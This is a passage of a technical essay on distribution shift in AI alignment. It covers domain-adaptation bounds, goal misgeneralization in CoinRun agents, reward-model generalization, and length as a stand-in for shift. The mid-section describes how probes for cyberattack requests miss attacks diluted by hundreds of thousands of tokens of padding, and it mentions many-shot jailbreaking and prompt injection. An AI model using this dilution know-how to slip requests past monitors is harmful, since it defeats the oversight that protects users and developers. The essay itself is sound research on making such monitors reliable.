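Learning theorists have studied how much a classifier's error can grow when its inputs change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result. It concerns rules with two possible outputs, so it applies directly to monitors, and to behavior that comes down to a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to report a failure. For every rule h in a class H, which contains all the rules the learner could have ended up with,

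ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ.

- ε_T(h) is the error rate of h on the new distribution.
- ε_S(h) is its error rate on the training distribution, which developers can measure on examples they held back.
- d_HΔH is a distance between the two distributions. For any two rules in H, take the rate at which they disagree on each distribution and find the difference between the two rates. The distance is twice the largest such difference, and the ½ cancels the factor of two.
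- λ is the lowest total error, summed over both distributions, that any single rule in H achieves.

A monitor with a training error of 2%, a ½ d_HΔH of 0.05 and a λ of 0.01 therefore errs on at most 8% of the new inputs. A finite-sample version of the bound adds a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows.

The proof compares h with h*, the rule that achieves λ. On the new distribution, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement there exceeds their disagreement on the training distribution by at most ½ d_HΔH. On the training distribution, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. If f and g both belong to H, the harm defined above is one of the differences over which d_HΔH takes the maximum, so the harm is at most ½ d_HΔH.

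The distance depends on which rules H contains. If H consists of "report every failure", "report visible failures" and "report nothing", ½ d_HΔH is 0.15 for the overnight set and 0 for the translated set, because translation changes neither the number of failures nor their visibility. If H also contains "report failures only in English", the value for the translated set rises to 0.20, because this rule agrees with g on all the training data but disagrees with g on all 200 failures in Swahili. The translated set is now the larger shift, although no text in either set has changed. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) illustrates the same point with two classifiers that give drastically different distances for the same pair of datasets.

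Ben-David and colleagues also consider a distance that does not depend on H, the L1 distance, which measures the largest difference over all possible sets of inputs. They reject it because finite samples cannot estimate it accurately and because it includes differences that could never cause a rule in H to err. The translated and overnight sets both have the maximum L1 distance from the training data, since neither shares any exact conversation with it. For large language models, d_HΔH has the same problem. These models can represent so many rules that some pair of rules will separate almost any two collections of text, which pushes ½ d_HΔH toward 1 and makes the bound useless. A useful distance would cover only the rules that training is likely to produce, but the theorem does not identify those.

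The λ term covers changes in what the right response is. When the hospital in the earlier example adopts its privacy rule without telling the assistant, nurses keep sending the same requests, so every distance between the old and new input distributions is zero. If the right response changes for 10% of requests, any fixed rule gets those requests wrong either before or after the change, so λ is at least 0.10. Developers can't estimate λ without correct responses for the new distribution, which they usually lack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that making the inputs more alike cannot help if even the best shared classifier performs badly. It also describes a recent approach called testable learning, in which the learner receives labeled training data and unlabeled new data and must either return a rule with low error or reject the new data.

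*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) similarly divides shifts into an observable part and a part that lies in unobserved variables, such as whether a patient has consented to share a result. The paper notes that established methods correct only for the observable part, and it derives worst-case bounds that depend on how strong the unobserved variables are.

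The bound also works in only one direction. A large distance permits a high error rate but does not cause one.

### Two goals that agreed in training

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever actions lead to reward, to train an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent still ran skillfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. In training, moving right had earned the same reward as getting the coin, and the agent had learned to move right. The test levels had the same kinds of scenery, enemies and obstacles as the training levels and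 differed only in the position of the coin.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They say it requires a training environment varied enough to teach robust skills, and a substitute goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not afterwards. They expect agents to be more likely to learn substitutes that are simpler or provide more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned rewards only for the chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, without introducing any new objects, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, including the half it didn't need.

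A single failure does not show which rule a system has learned. During training, the coin was always next to a wall, so the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply going right. The researchers made the wall passable, and the agent kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. Two parts of the system had learned different wrong rules from the same experience, and a shift that exposes one may not expose the other.

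The training data do not determine the intended rule either. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the developers wanted the agent to find lines or yellow things, so a researcher has to state the intended rule g before measuring any harm.

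More varied training can remove the problem. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the CoinRun agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) separately reproduced the original failure and trained another agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. That agent reached coins anywhere. A level with its coin on the far left was out of distribution for both agents, but only the original pursued the wrong goal. The learning method can also matter. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to pursue the coin when it kept learning on the test levels without reward information.

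The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that the division between "in distribution" and "out of distribution" is too coarse, because generalization depends on how far an input lies from training and in what ways. It compares training data to an island, using a network trained to recognize forks as an example. A new fork of a familiar design, seen from a familiar angle, is near the shore, where the author thinks most current evaluations are. If the training forks had three or five tines, a fork with four is in a lake, with training data on either side. If they had three to five tines, a fork with six is in a bay, because it is familiar in every respect but one. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a transparent table is far out to sea, as running the world would be for a model trained as a chatbot.

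The picture separates a dimension that matters, such as the number of tines, from one that doesn't, such as the lighting, while a single distance combines them. But even position along the right dimension isn't enough to predict whether an agent will behave as intended. The agent trained with the coin in the rightmost 20% of each level still found the coin when it was on the far left, well outside the training range on the dimension that mattered. Small variations in the coin's position during training had been enough to make "get the coin" more rewarding than "go to the end". The important difference between the two agents was whether their training had distinguished these two rules.

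### Losing competence and losing alignment

A model may also depart from the intended rule because it cannot do the task. Langosco and colleagues argue that this is usually less dangerous, since an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. They propose a formal test of whether an agent's path is better explained by assuming that it is pursuing a goal or that it isn't. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for where its goal used to be was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

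A more practical approach uses a reference model, which is a comparison system trained on the shifted data itself. Write f_Q for its rule. The harm then splits into two parts:

Pr_Q[f ≠ g] − Pr_P[f ≠ g] = (Pr_Q[f ≠ g] − Pr_Q[f_Q ≠ g]) + (Pr_Q[f_Q ≠ g] − Pr_P[f ≠ g]).

The first bracket measures lost generalization, and the second measures how much harder the test is. Suppose a monitor errs on 2% of familiar inputs and 30% of shifted ones, and the reference model errs on 25% of the shifted ones. Of the monitor's 28-point increase in error, 5 points are lost generalization and 23 come from the harder test.

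In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this comparison for reward models, with the now outdated LLaMA language models. They trained each reward model to recognize which of two responses better follows an instruction, using one dataset for training and another for testing. S is the reward model's accuracy on the test dataset, and T is the accuracy of a model tuned on the same kind of data as the test, which estimates what the model is capable of. They call S/T elicitation. They also compute differential elicitation, (S − Z)/T, where Z is the accuracy of choosing the response that is more predictable under the pretrained model. With S = 0.60, T = 0.80 and Z = 0.50, elicitation is 0.75 but differential elicitation is only 0.125, because most of the accuracy was available without training on instructions.

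The study covered 69 shifts. Some were meant only to be extreme, such as a change of subject or language. A model trained to judge Python programming answers reached 84% accuracy on questions about US history, an elicitation of 87%. Other shifts tested whether a model had learned a specific wrong rule. In one, the instruction forbade something but mentioned a $100 reward for doing it, and reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient response. Even models that did well on the extreme shifts failed tests like this. Larger models generalized better across the extreme shifts but, on average, no better across the shifts that tested for wrong rules. If researchers had tested only the extreme shifts, they could have concluded that the models had learned to judge whether a response follows instructions, and that scale was making them better at it.

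Differential elicitation helps explain the good results. With standard fine-tuning, it averaged only 0.07 on the extreme shifts, so choosing the more predictable response would have done almost as well. Across all the shifts, a reward model's accuracy correlated at 0.7 with Z and hardly at all with T, so the failures had little to do with a lack of capability. On the 15 shifts the researchers selected as a benchmark, differential elicitation averaged 4% with standard fine-tuning and 12% with the best method, against a rough ceiling of 48%.

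T is an imperfect measure of capability. Tuning a model on the same kind of data as the test can teach it a new skill, and Clymer and colleagues suspect this happened with some simple logic puzzles. The tuned model can also exploit accidental clues in the data, so for some tests Clymer and colleagues made a cleaned version and measured T on that. Even a high T does not show that the model has a general concept of following instructions.

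There is reason to expect competence to survive some shifts that break alignment. A calculation error often crashes the program or produces conflicting numbers, so a model can notice and correct it whatever its goal is. An assistant that reports only visible failures gets no such signal when it omits a hidden one. Recent studies measure competence and alignment separately. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, found that changing an input's form but not its meaning often left most of a model's competence intact while making its alignment fail much more often. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, had a language model label incoherent or badly repetitive answers as degenerate, and excluded any evaluation where at least a quarter of the answers were degenerate. This filter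 removes models that no longer write coherently, but it can't identify a model that fluently gives bad medical advice out of ignorance.

### Avoiding a circular definition

Harm depends on how the model behaves on Q, so nobody can measure it before running the model there. If a shift matters only when it causes harm, no proxy for it can be tested independently of the model's behavior. A researcher could decide that prompt length matters only after seeing the model fail on long prompts, and a claim of robustness would then mean only that the model withstands the shifts that don't break it, which is true of any model.

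Researchers who build detectors for unfamiliar inputs face the same difficulty. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for such detectors, defines out-of-distribution data as data with very low probability under a reference distribution, and discusses an alternative description, "test samples to which the model cannot generalize". *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) holds that whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on both the data and the model, and that a definition without the model describes outlier detection instead. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) considers the term ambiguous, because building a test set requires subjective choices about what counts, and distinguishes inputs outside a distribution from inputs outside a particular model's scope. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*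 (2024) calls the term a misnomer for many applications and redefines it by whether people can rely on the model's predictions. This last definition suits a warning system, whose users want to hear about likely errors, but it makes a robustness claim circular, because whether an input counts as out-of-distribution already depends on how reliably the model handles it.

One solution is to separate harm from exposure. Before the test, the researcher lists wrong rules that fit the training data about as well as the intended one. The exposure of Q to a wrong rule f′ is Pr_Q[f′ ≠ g] − Pr_P[f′ ≠ g]. This has the same form as harm, but the researcher can calculate it without running the model. The overnight test set has an exposure of 0.15 to the rule "report visible failures", whichever assistant is tested. The harm is 15 points for an assistant that learned this rule and zero for one that learned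 to report everything.

A shift proxy should track exposure, so researchers can test a proxy by checking whether it does. If longer prompts do not raise exposure to any rule on the list, length is a poor proxy, whether or not the model passes. If a competent model fails on a test set with no exposure to any listed rule, the list is missing a rule. The main weakness of this approach is that researchers can list only the rules they think of. For example, someone who had listed "move to the wall" for CoinRun might not have thought of "move right".

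A theory of how training shapes behavior could supply rules that researchers would not otherwise think to list. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) proposes that how far a learned behavior spreads depends on how the persona that the training context brings out compares with the model's default persona. If researchers can measure both personas before testing the model in other contexts, they can make a falsifiable prediction about how far the behavior will spread.

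Mukherjee and colleagues make testable predictions without naming a mechanism. They fine-tuned five models on answers with a bad trait in one subject, such as unsafe medical advice, and measured how often the trait appeared in other subjects, such as do-it-yourself repairs. They converted the rates to a probit scale, which expresses percentages in standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. On this scale, the rates inside and outside the training subject fell close to a straight line for each pair of subjects, across models and most training settings. They then left out one model at a time and predicted its rates from a line fitted to the others. The median R², where 1 means perfect prediction, was 0.94 for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and 0.67 for unsafe advice.

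These lines could reveal the effects of rules that nobody has thought of. But researchers need failure rates from earlier models to fit a line for a pair of subjects, so the method cannot predict behavior in a situation they have never tested. Some models also depart from the pattern. For the shift from extreme sports to medicine, one model had a slope of 0.16, while the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

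The same study provides evidence that harm depends on the model as well as on the data. With the same subjects and questions, the slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when the researchers updated only three early layers of the network and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. If the rate of unsafe advice starts at 50% in both subjects and rises to 84% in medicine, the first slope implies a rise to about 74% in do-it-yourself advice, and the second to about 64%.

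*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes another approach, which engineers of autonomous vehicles use. They define in advance the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, and make safety claims only about those. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside this domain, but a European sign is inside it even if the car never learned to recognize it, so missing that sign counts as a fault in the model. A company could likewise limit its alignment claim to coding sessions with a user present. The approach is harder to use for a general-purpose assistant, because the company would have to define a domain that covers nearly everything people ask for.

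### Sampling requirements as well as inputs

All these approaches need a description of the intended rule, which developers can seldom write in full. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) represent the rule as a large population of specific requirements. Each requirement consists of a loss function that scores behavior, a distribution of situations, and a threshold for acceptable loss. For the coding assistant, one requirement might be to leave at most 1% of failures unreported in overnight runs, and another to leave at most 2% unreported in long sessions. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call each requirement a proxy, meaning a stand-in for what the developers want, not for distribution shift.

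Their basic objective is the probability that a model violates a requirement drawn at random from the population. Exceeding a requirement earns no extra credit, so an excellent record on visible failures cannot offset a bad record overnight. Developers can also give rare situations as much weight as they choose. In their driving example, a model could improve its average imitation of human drivers on ordinary roads while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards, and a separate requirement for hazards would detect this.

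The misalignment gap measures how well success in training carries over to new requirements. The penalty for each requirement is the square of the amount by which the model exceeds the threshold, or zero if the model meets the requirement. The gap is the average penalty over the whole population of requirements minus the average over the training requirements. This resembles the harm of moving from P to Q, except that the shift is from familiar requirements to new ones. A small gap is reassuring only if the model also does well on the training requirements.

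An evaluator can estimate the gap by drawing new requirements at random and testing the fixed model on new examples of each. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that estimating it to within ε can take on the order of 1/ε² new requirements, even if the evaluator knows the model's exact score on each one. Halving the error can therefore take about four times as many requirements, and testing more examples of the same requirements cannot make up for having too few.

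A simpler procedure accepts a model only if it passes every sampled requirement. Suppose losses range from 0 to 1, and an evaluator wants to catch models whose loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5% of requirements. By the procedure's formula, testing 120 requirements with 35 examples each gives such a model at most a 5% chance of passing. The guarantee holds only if the developers fixed the model before the test. If they use the results to improve the model, they need new requirements to test it again.

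This approach avoids the circularity because the evaluator specifies the population before seeing how the model behaves. It also tests whether the model meets requirements it was not trained on, rather than whether an input is out of distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when training on some requirements leads a model to satisfy others, and how to choose the population, on which all their guarantees depend. They warn that many near-duplicate requirements can leave out important parts of the task, and that an AI system used to generate requirements may share blind spots with the model under test.

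## Length as a stand-in for shift

When researchers test a system on longer inputs, "longer" may mean more tokens in the prompt, more turns in the conversation, longer responses or more steps of reasoning. These quantities can vary separately. A user who pastes a code repository into a chat and asks one question sends several hundred thousand tokens in a single turn, while forty turns of small talk may total only two thousand.

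None of these increases raises a test set's exposure by itself, as the padded conversations with the coding assistant showed. The content of the extra text can matter more than its amount. Kramár and colleagues mention many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with hundreds of examples of harmful behavior. Measured by token count, an equally long prompt of ordinary code would be just as large a shift.

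### Short attacks in very long prompts

Long prompts can still cause a monitor to fail. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how their probes for cyberattack requests, trained on short prompts, handled prompts of around 900,000 tokens. The training set contained 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns.

To make the long prompts, the researchers had Gemini recall several public code repositories related to each request, then padded the request with that code almost to the model's limit of about a million tokens. They put harmful requests at the start of the prompt, at the end, or just before the last repository. They generated 2,147 long attacks but discarded 1,711 because the underlying requests also appeared in the training data. They set each probe's alarm threshold using separate data that contained no long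 prompts.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, long prompts added to training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Maximum probe with 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
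| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

The prompted monitors are language models instructed to classify the user's prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed slightly fewer long attacks than short ones. The smaller Flash Lite, given the same instructions, missed more than half of the long ones.

The attention probe whose training included long prompts can serve as a reference model. It missed only 1.34% of long attacks, so the long test was not harder than the short one. The ordinary attention probe's miss rate rose by 77.9 points, which by the earlier formula is 86.5 points of lost generalization minus 8.6 points because the long test was easier. The comparison is slightly unfair to the ordinary probe, which flagged no harmless long prompts and could have caught more attacks with a lower threshold. Adding the long prompts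 made training cost 22 times as much, so the researchers looked for probes that could learn from short prompts alone.

### How averages miss attacks and maxima raise false alarms

The linear probe gives every token a score and averages the scores. Suppose that harmful tokens score +4, harmless tokens score −1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the average is above 0. An attack of 500 tokens in a prompt of 1,000 gives an average of

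(500 × 4 − 500 × 1) / 1,000 = +1.5.

The same attack in a prompt of 900,000 tokens gives

(500 × 4 − 899,500 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −1.0.

The probe gives each harmful token the same score as before, but the padding has diluted the attack. In this example, the alarm stops once the prompt reaches 2,500 tokens, so a test could reveal the problem with far fewer than 900,000.

An attention probe computes a weighted average and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. In the example, the harmful tokens need more than 20% of the total weight to raise an alarm. In the short prompt, they have 50% even if every token counts equally. In the long one, each harmful token needs about 450 times the weight of a harmless one, and training on short prompts does little to produce such a large ratio.

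Taking the maximum avoids dilution, because one high-scoring token triggers an alarm however much text surrounds it. But every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens triggers an alarm about 0.1% of the time. For one of 900,000 tokens, the probability is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000, or about 59%.

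The probe with 20 heads scores tokens in 20 separate ways and adds up the highest score from each. It caught every long attack but flagged 82.14% of the harmless long prompts, compared with 1.12% of the harmless short ones. As a compromise, the rolling-window probe computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so distant code cannot dilute an attack and a single odd token has less influence.

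These rates also depend on how the researchers set the threshold. In their main results, a miss counted a tenth as much as a false alarm on ordinary traffic. In an earlier version of the analysis, it counted a fiftieth as much. With the earlier weighting, the 20-head probe flagged 23.40% of harmless long prompts instead of 82.14%, but another probe, designed by an automated search, missed 30.30% of long attacks instead of 4.76%. The choice of weighting could therefore change which probes seem to cope with length.

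The failures can be explained by wrong rules that training on short prompts did not rule out. If an attack usually takes up most of a short prompt, "flag prompts that are mostly harmful" usually gives the same result as "flag prompts that contain a harmful request". Padding makes the two rules disagree, so the first often fails on a padded test set. The same padding did not measurably hurt the performance of a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, which evidently uses some other rule. Token count is therefore not enough to judge how severe a shift is without some information about the monitor.

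Adding turns gave different results from adding tokens. In the multi-turn attacks, a conversation starts harmless or ambiguous and gradually becomes malicious. The attention probe whose training included long prompts missed 1.34% of long attacks but 29.34% of multi-turn attacks. A linear probe that tracked a moving average of its scores missed only 5.41% of the multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so the probes had little opportunity to learn the pattern. Still, the monitors rank differently on the two tests, so the tests are not interchangeable measures of "robustness to length".

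### Separating length from what comes with it

Kramár and colleagues wanted to know whether their monitors would work on realistic long prompts, and the test is a good one for that purpose. It is less suited to showing that length caused the failures, because the long attacks came from different requests than the short ones. They also differed in what share of the text was harmful, where the request appeared and whether related code was present.

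The harmful share of a prompt is especially hard to separate from its length, because the number of harmful tokens equals the share times the length. Lengthening a prompt therefore changes either the share or the number. Comparing several versions of the same attack can still help. The last column below gives the average score from the earlier example.

| Version | Prompt tokens | Harmful tokens | Harmful share | Average score |
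|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | +1.5 |
| Padded | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | −0.75 |
| Padded, with a longer attack | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% | +1.5 |
| Original length, with a shorter attack | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | −0.75 |

A monitor that averages its scores will catch the attack in the first and third versions and miss it in the others, which identifies dilution as the cause. A monitor that misses the attack in both 10,000-token versions but catches it in both short ones is affected more by length itself than by dilution. Rewriting an attack to be longer or shorter may change the request in it, so a researcher would need many attacks and several rewrites of each.

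*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) comes close to this design. The researchers built prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens from numbered sentences taken from social media and Wikipedia comments, and asked three open models to list the numbers of the harmful ones. They varied the prompt length, the share of harmful sentences, their position and whether the harm was explicit, with 128 random prompts for each setting. The models found a smaller proportion of the harmful sentences as prompts grew longer, and generally did best when the harmful ones came at the beginning. But at a fixed share, longer prompts contain more harmful sentences to find. With 5% harmful text and about 30 tokens per sentence, a 600-token prompt has one and a 6,000-token prompt has ten, so some of the decline may come from having to produce a longer list.

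The type of padding matters too, and two studies disagree on whether length does harm without distracting content. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) placed the information needed for a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and padding in between. With 30,000 tokens of padding, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the full text of 970 out of 1,000 exam questions exactly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. The study then replaced the padding with blank space, and finally masked it so that the model could not attend to it. With 30,000 masked tokens, two open models still lost between 7.9 and 50 percentage points, depending on the task.

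Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that masking is a poor control for length. Masked tokens still count toward the position of everything after them, which leaves a long gap in the numbering that was absent from the model's training. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long prompt and asked for the code. A small Qwen model was right 96% to 99% of the time with 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text, but 48% to 54% of the time with the same text masked. Masking, which was meant to isolate the effect of length, introduced another shift, and a manipulation check is meant to detect such problems. Accuracy was lowest, at 11% to 21% in prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, when the prompt contained competing statements in the same format, some giving a different code for the river.

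On exam questions, the same Qwen model's accuracy was 59.1% without padding. With equal amounts of padding, about 4,000 tokens, it was 57.5% for neutral text, 53.9% when that text was masked, and 36.0% for blank space. Liu's retrieval results cover one artificial task and models of at most 3 billion parameters, and Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning. Together, the studies give good reason to doubt that blank or masked padding is a neutral way to lengthen a prompt, but they don't establish how much harm length does when the padding is neutral.

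The effect of length also varies between larger models. Du and colleagues added 30,000 tokens of blank space to the same exam questions for several commercial models that are now old. GPT-4o's score fell by 1.0 point, while the score of one of Anthropic's Claude models fell by 67.6 points.

A newer monitor handles much longer sessions with few false alarms. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on sessions of up to 221,200 tokens. The probe updates a running memory at each token. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in their validation data, which they describe as challenging. It then flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the longest of which had 1.02 million tokens. So a session several times longer than any in training need not cause many false alarms. Detection got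 worse as more text preceded the harmful part, both for probes and for language models used as monitors. But Alfano and colleagues warn that the sessions also differed in content, so they cannot attribute the decline to length alone. Only 29 sessions reached 128,000 preceding tokens.

To attribute a failure to length, researchers would need to use the same requests in every version of the test and pad them to different lengths with visible, neutral text. They would report results separately for each position of the request in the prompt, and compare them with results from padding that resembles or contradicts the request. They would also test a reference model trained on long prompts to see whether the added length had made the task harder. To test a monitor, they would also need harmless prompts of each length to measure false alarms, since a monitor could catch every harmful prompt by flagging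 everything.

### Length as a measure of difficulty

Researchers also use length as a stand-in for difficulty, since a longer question may have more premises and a longer answer may require more steps. On this view, a shift to longer tasks tests whether a model that learned from easy examples behaves well on hard ones. Developers care about this because they can check a model's work more reliably on easy tasks.

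Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, included the number of words in the question and the number of characters in the answer among seven measures of difficulty. The others were school grade, expert rating, type of cognitive skill, number of reasoning steps and a measure based on models' errors. For the two length measures, they called the shortest 30% of items easy and the longest 30% hard. They then computed, from accuracy on hard questions,

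(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised),

where "Easy" and "Hard" refer to training on easy or hard examples and "Unsupervised" to no training. If accuracy is 60% without training, 70% after hard examples and 68% after easy ones, easy examples have provided 80% of the benefit. With Llama-2-70b, a model from 2023, the figure was usually between 70% and 100%. It fell when the gap was wide. For college-level science questions it was 74% with eighth-grade training examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

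The model's accuracy fell as difficulty rose on every measure, so each seems to capture something about difficulty. But the measures correlated only weakly, so a test set that is hard by one measure can contain many items that are easy by another.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the answers of several thousand language models. They used item response theory, which educational testers developed to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. In the simplest version, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

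1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with β = 0 and a 27% chance with β = 2. The researchers fitted these values to public results on six sets of questions and used Spearman correlation to compare the difficulty ranking with older measures.

| Question set | Measure | Correlation with difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | answer length | 0.56 |
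| MATH | reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | answer length | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | answer length | −0.28 |

The values of 0.56 and 0.49 were the highest for any human-based measure on any dataset. Even at 0.56, answer length accounts for only about 31% (0.56²) of the variation in difficulty rank, and on other question sets longer answers go with slightly easier questions. Someone who lengthens a test therefore can't assume, without checking, that it has become harder or easier.

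Kordi and colleagues then divided each set into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. The benefit of training was greatest at neighboring levels and shrank with distance, sometimes until the model did worse than it had without training. They suggest that earlier studies overestimated generalization because human measures of difficulty had mixed easy and hard questions. That is plausible, but Hase and colleagues also make a different comparison, between training on easy questions and training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues mainly compare training with no training. Difficulty estimated from one generation of models also may not hold for the next.

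The length of a model's reasoning is no better a guide to shift. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports that five reasoning models wrote somewhat longer reasoning on puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) finds that reasoning length roughly tracks difficulty on problems close to the training distribution, but not on problems with a different structure. Reasoning length would then be least informative about difficulty after a large shift, when a researcher would most want to know whether a failure came from a harder task. Length can also distort research on difficulty. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) compares how models' internal states change on easy and hard problems, and its main result changes once the analysis corrects for output length.

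### Reward models and long answers

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are overrepresented among those that people prefer in the training data. A reward model can therefore learn to prefer longer responses instead of better ones, and a language model trained on its scores may become wordy without becoming more helpful.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for length bias while holding correctness fixed. For each school mathematics problem in a set, they collected a correct answer and an incorrect one of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had a language model expand the correct answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is the original or the expanded version.

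All five reward models had a statistically significant length bias, but in different directions. The oldest, built on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when both answers had ordinary lengths, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was longer. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short incorrect answer over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far.

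The researchers also intervened inside the reward models. They subtracted the average activations for the short correct answers from those for the long ones to get a direction associated with verbosity, then removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score. This reduced the bias in both the old and the new models without lowering accuracy on short answers. The intervention is better evidence than a correlation because changing the model's internal representation of verbosity changed its choices. But expanding an answer may alter its clarity as well as its length, so the direction may not represent length alone.

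Treating length as pure error also causes problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Bu and colleagues on two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer response. *BiasReducer* (2026) selects real pairs of responses in which people preferred the shorter or more plainly formatted one, rather than rewriting responses artificially.

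Pairs in which the correct answer is shorter test whether a reward model relies on length to judge quality. Making all responses longer does not test this. Suppose a correct answer has 200 words and an incorrect one has 150. A reward model that prefers longer responses picks the correct one, and still does if both become three times as long. If the correct answer were instead cut to 100 words, the model would pick the incorrect one, revealing its preference for length even though the test responses are shorter overall.

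## Held-out datasets, topics and formats

A researcher can test a system on prompts from a dataset that wasn't used in its training. Examples from one dataset tend to share a layout, a style and a set of labeling rules, and a system can come to depend on any of these. Testing on new examples from the same dataset won't reveal this dependence. A different dataset can, but it usually changes all of these features and the topic at once, so a researcher can't tell from a drop in accuracy alone which change caused it.

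### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, examined monitors that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain requests for harmful help, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model processes, such as an email. The harmless prompts include business emails and everyday questions. Fomin trained a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones.

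Researchers usually test such a probe by cross-validation. They shuffle all the prompts and divide them into, say, five parts, then train on four parts and test on the fifth, repeating this until each part has served as the test. Every dataset then contributes to both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing divides the prompts by source instead:

1. Set aside one whole dataset.
2. Train a new probe on all the others.
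3. Test the probe on the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat for every dataset, then report the results for each one and for all of them pooled.

The probe's AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

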